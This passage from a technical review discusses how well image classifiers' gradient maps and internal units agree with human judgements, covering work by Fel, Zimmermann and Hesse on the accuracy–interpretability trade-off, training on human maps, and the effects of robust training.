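The average of all ClickMe maps is a more useful reference point. It is brightest near the centre, where ImageNet photographs usually show the object. Fel and colleagues compared this average map, which is the same for every image, with the individual human maps. The gradients of only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with the human maps better than the average map did.

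### Agreement falls among the most accurate networks

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but an alignment of only 22%. BagNet-33 had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%, so alignment does not fall steadily with accuracy over the whole range. Fel and colleagues describe the relationship as a trade-off and draw a Pareto front, which reflects the best networks rather than the average one.

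Noisy gradients probably don't explain the pattern, because it remained when the researchers reduced the maps' resolution by a factor of 4 or 16, which should average out most pixel-level noise. The researchers suggest that the newest networks may recognise objects better than people do, using features that people miss, or may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet.

Another possibility is that the decline is specific to gradient maps. For a vision transformer, Fel and colleagues also computed attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes. These maps correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.393. The same network's gradient maps had an alignment of 28.7%, which is a correlation of about 0.19 before division by 0.66. Even if the attention rollout figure has already been divided by 0.66, it is still clearly higher than 0.287. A comparison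 based on attention rollout or GradCAM might therefore show a different trend.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether networks use the important parts of an image as people do. They showed 199 people images in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible. The participants had just over half a second to decide whether each image contained an animal, and the networks classified the same images. More accurate networks again tended to match people less closely, and BagNet-33 matched them best.

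How well a network's map matched human maps did not reliably predict how closely the network agreed with people in the animal test. Among networks without special training on human maps, similarity to people in that test had a correlation of 0.51 with ClickMe alignment but a non-significant 0.21 with Clicktionary alignment. A network can have a map that people find plausible and still need different parts of the image to recognise the object.

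### Robust networks and human maps

Fel and colleagues group together 13 networks trained for robustness, some to noise and others to attacks, and do not compare them with vanilla networks of similar accuracy. DenseNet-121, a vanilla CNN, had the highest alignment with human attention, at 38%. None of the 13 robust networks scored higher, despite their cleaner gradients.

Robust training could still improve alignment relative to a suitable vanilla network. Testing this would require two comparisons. Comparing a robust ResNet-50 with the vanilla ResNet-50 would show the full effect of changing the training. The robust network has much lower clean accuracy, so comparing it with a vanilla network of equal accuracy would show whether robust networks agree with people more than their accuracy predicts.

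In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports a link between robustness and explanations that agree with people, especially for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than their input does. This limit makes the networks harder to attack without training them on attacked images, so the link may not carry over to adversarial training.

*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) uses successful attacks instead of attribution maps. It computes the Spearman correlation between the perturbation that fools a network and the human ClickMe map for the same image. A network can require a large perturbation and still score low if the perturbation changes parts of the image that people consider unimportant. More accurate networks scored lower here too. This suggests that the decline in agreement is not limited to logit gradients, but the evidence is not fully independent because the attacks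 follow the gradient of the loss.

### Training on human maps

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to agree with the ClickMe maps, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. If $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ the human map, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\Big\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss and the last is weight decay. In the middle term, $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of $N$ resolutions, because people's clicks are not precise to the pixel. The function $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a network can't lower the loss just by making its gradients smaller. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to regions of above-average importance. Training images without a human map are left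 out of the middle term.

The vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by about 4%. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0's alignment rose a lot, but its accuracy improved very little.

The trade-off is therefore not necessary. Ordinary training tends to produce accurate networks whose gradients match human attention poorly, but the same architectures can match it much better without losing accuracy. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in alignment. Fel and colleagues confirmed that their training recipe without human maps only matched the published accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They don't report this check for the transformer, so part of its 4% gain in accuracy could come from the recipe.

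A higher alignment score also doesn't mean the new maps are more faithful, because the harmonizer optimises the gradient map directly. If it uses logit gradients, a network could meet part of the harmonizer's target through the kind of logit shift Srinivas and Fleuret described, without changing any prediction. The transformer's attention rollout barely changed, with a correlation of 0.393 before harmonization and 0.38 after.

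The animal test is better evidence of a real change. The harmonized transformer's decisions about partly hidden images were much more like people's, although its training included no such task, so its behaviour must have changed along with its maps. Deleting the newly highlighted regions and measuring the drop in probability would help show whether the network relies on them.

### Predicting what activates a unit

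An attribution map can match human expectations without helping anyone predict what the network will do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) directly measured how well people could predict the behavior of single units inside a network, but not the network's decisions. In a CNN, a unit is one feature map averaged over all positions.

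For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The correct answer depends on the network's activations, so an explanation does not score well just because it looks sensible.

The 18 reference images were ImageNet photographs in one version and feature visualisations in the other, which are synthetic images made by starting from noise and following the gradient that raises or lowers the unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine networks, with 30 people per unit. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, the transformer ViT-B, a robust ResNet-50, and CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

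With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from about 60% to 85%, but accuracy had no visible relationship with how well people understood the units. With feature visualisations, people did somewhat worse on the more accurate networks. They did worse on ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

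The robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than the vanilla one when people saw feature visualisations. It beat every other network tested that way except GoogLeNet. With photographs, most differences between networks were not significant.

This resembles the result for attribution maps, where robust training helped only methods that differentiate down to the pixels. Feature visualisation also follows the gradient down to the pixels, so a robust network produces clearer synthetic images. If the units themselves had become much easier to understand, people should have done clearly better with photographs too, because photographs don't depend on the gradient. The improvement was in the weaker of the two methods, since photographs were far more helpful than feature visualisations for every network, including the robust one.

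The study could have missed a small benefit, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points. The scores of around 80% overstate how well people understand the units. The researchers repeated the test on the vanilla and CLIP versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply, and was close to chance with feature visualisations.

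### From nine networks to 835

Human tests are too expensive for large numbers of networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network that predicts how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. With plus signs for strong activation and minus signs for weak, each new image has a preference for the strong references:

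$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

The probability of a correct choice is then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]}}$$

where $k$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 choices.

The automated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 for single units, close to the estimated limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the method to pick the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 before any person had seen them. New participants did best on the units picked as easy and worst on those picked as hard.

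Across 835 networks and more than 70 million units, more accurate networks had less interpretable units, with a rank correlation of roughly −0.55. The earlier study, which had nine networks, could easily have missed this, since a rank correlation in a sample that small must reach about 0.7 in size to be significant. Accuracy still leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the networks' average scores differed little, from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet ranked first.

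The same pattern appeared during the training of a single ResNet-50. Its average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through ImageNet, then fell as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple detectors, such as for colours, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. If so, a high score partly reflects how simple the detectors are. A unit that responds to blue is easy to understand, but does little to explain why the network chose "fireboat".

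This suggests that robust networks might score highly, since Chen and colleagues found more colour and texture detectors in them. The correlation across 835 networks can't test that, because almost all of them come from a general library of pre-trained models and differ in many ways besides robustness.

### Newer results on the decline

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether better networks are harder for people to understand. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where in a new image a feature would activate. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People consistently found the features of self-supervised and foundation transformers less interpretable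 than those of transformers trained on labels. This fits the earlier finding that newer training methods and larger datasets do not make networks easier to understand.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports the opposite relationship for CNNs. Its automated measures include how clear a unit's concept is and whether the unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Smaller and less accurate CNNs usually scored as less interpretable, as did vision transformers. Both this work and the study of 835 networks infer interpretability from images that activate a unit, so the choice of measure or networks can apparently reverse the relationship with accuracy.

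Agreement with people also depends on what they are asked to judge. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared networks with people's judgements of which objects are similar, instead of with maps of important pixels. Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets agreed with people better than those trained on ImageNet alone, although the results suggest that scale by itself will not be enough to match human judgements. A network can group objects more as people do even if its gradient highlights different pixels from the ones people consider important.

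### Accuracy, robustness and object focus in 326 networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet networks on nine criteria. They left out explainability because it depends on the attribution method, but they included object focus, which is closely related to what localisation scores are meant to measure. They measured it by replacing each photograph's background with one from another class and recording how much accuracy dropped. Unlike the RIVAL10 test, this adds no noise.

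Eleven of the networks have both a vanilla and an adversarially trained version. The table gives averages for some of the criteria. Each of the three robustness scores is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on clean images.

| Criterion | Vanilla | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Robustness to corruption | 0.66 | 0.62 |
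| Robustness to new styles | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preference for shape over texture | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Adversarial training barely changed object focus, and the difference was not significant. The change was in the direction Moayeri and colleagues reported, but far too small to suggest that robust networks in general rely much more on the background. They studied ResNets, whereas the networks here average 86 million weights, more than three times as many as a ResNet-50, so the effect may be specific to smaller or older designs. The table gives no sign that adversarial training makes networks concentrate on the object.

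Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to new styles, but the gain from 0.60 to 0.63 was not significant either. These scores are divided by clean accuracy, and the gain disappears without that division. Multiplying the average scores by the average clean accuracies gives an accuracy on restyled images of roughly 49% for the vanilla networks and 47% for the robust ones.

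Across all 326 networks, robustness to attacks had no significant correlation with robustness to corruption or to new styles. Robustness to attacks can also rise while the other two fall in networks that were not adversarially trained. One training recipe used no attacked images, only long training, data augmentation and a loss that treats each class as a separate decision. In 19 networks, it raised robustness to attacks from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered robustness to new styles from 0.52 to 0.31 and robustness to corruption from 0.50 to 0.06.

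The built-in explanations of B-cos networks did well on the single-deletion benchmark, but the networks had lower object focus than standard versions of the same 12 networks (0.90 against 0.93) and were less robust to attacks, corruption and new styles. An architecture can therefore make explanations more faithful while making the network rely slightly more on the background.

More accurate networks generally had higher object focus, which makes the decline in human alignment harder to explain. If their gradients differed from human attention because they had learned to use backgrounds as shortcuts, replacing the background should hurt their performance more. They may use parts of the object that people don't mark, such as a dog's fur instead of its face, or their gradients may reflect less accurately what they use. Measuring how much of each network's gradient falls anywhere on the object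 would help separate these explanations, because fur and face would count equally.
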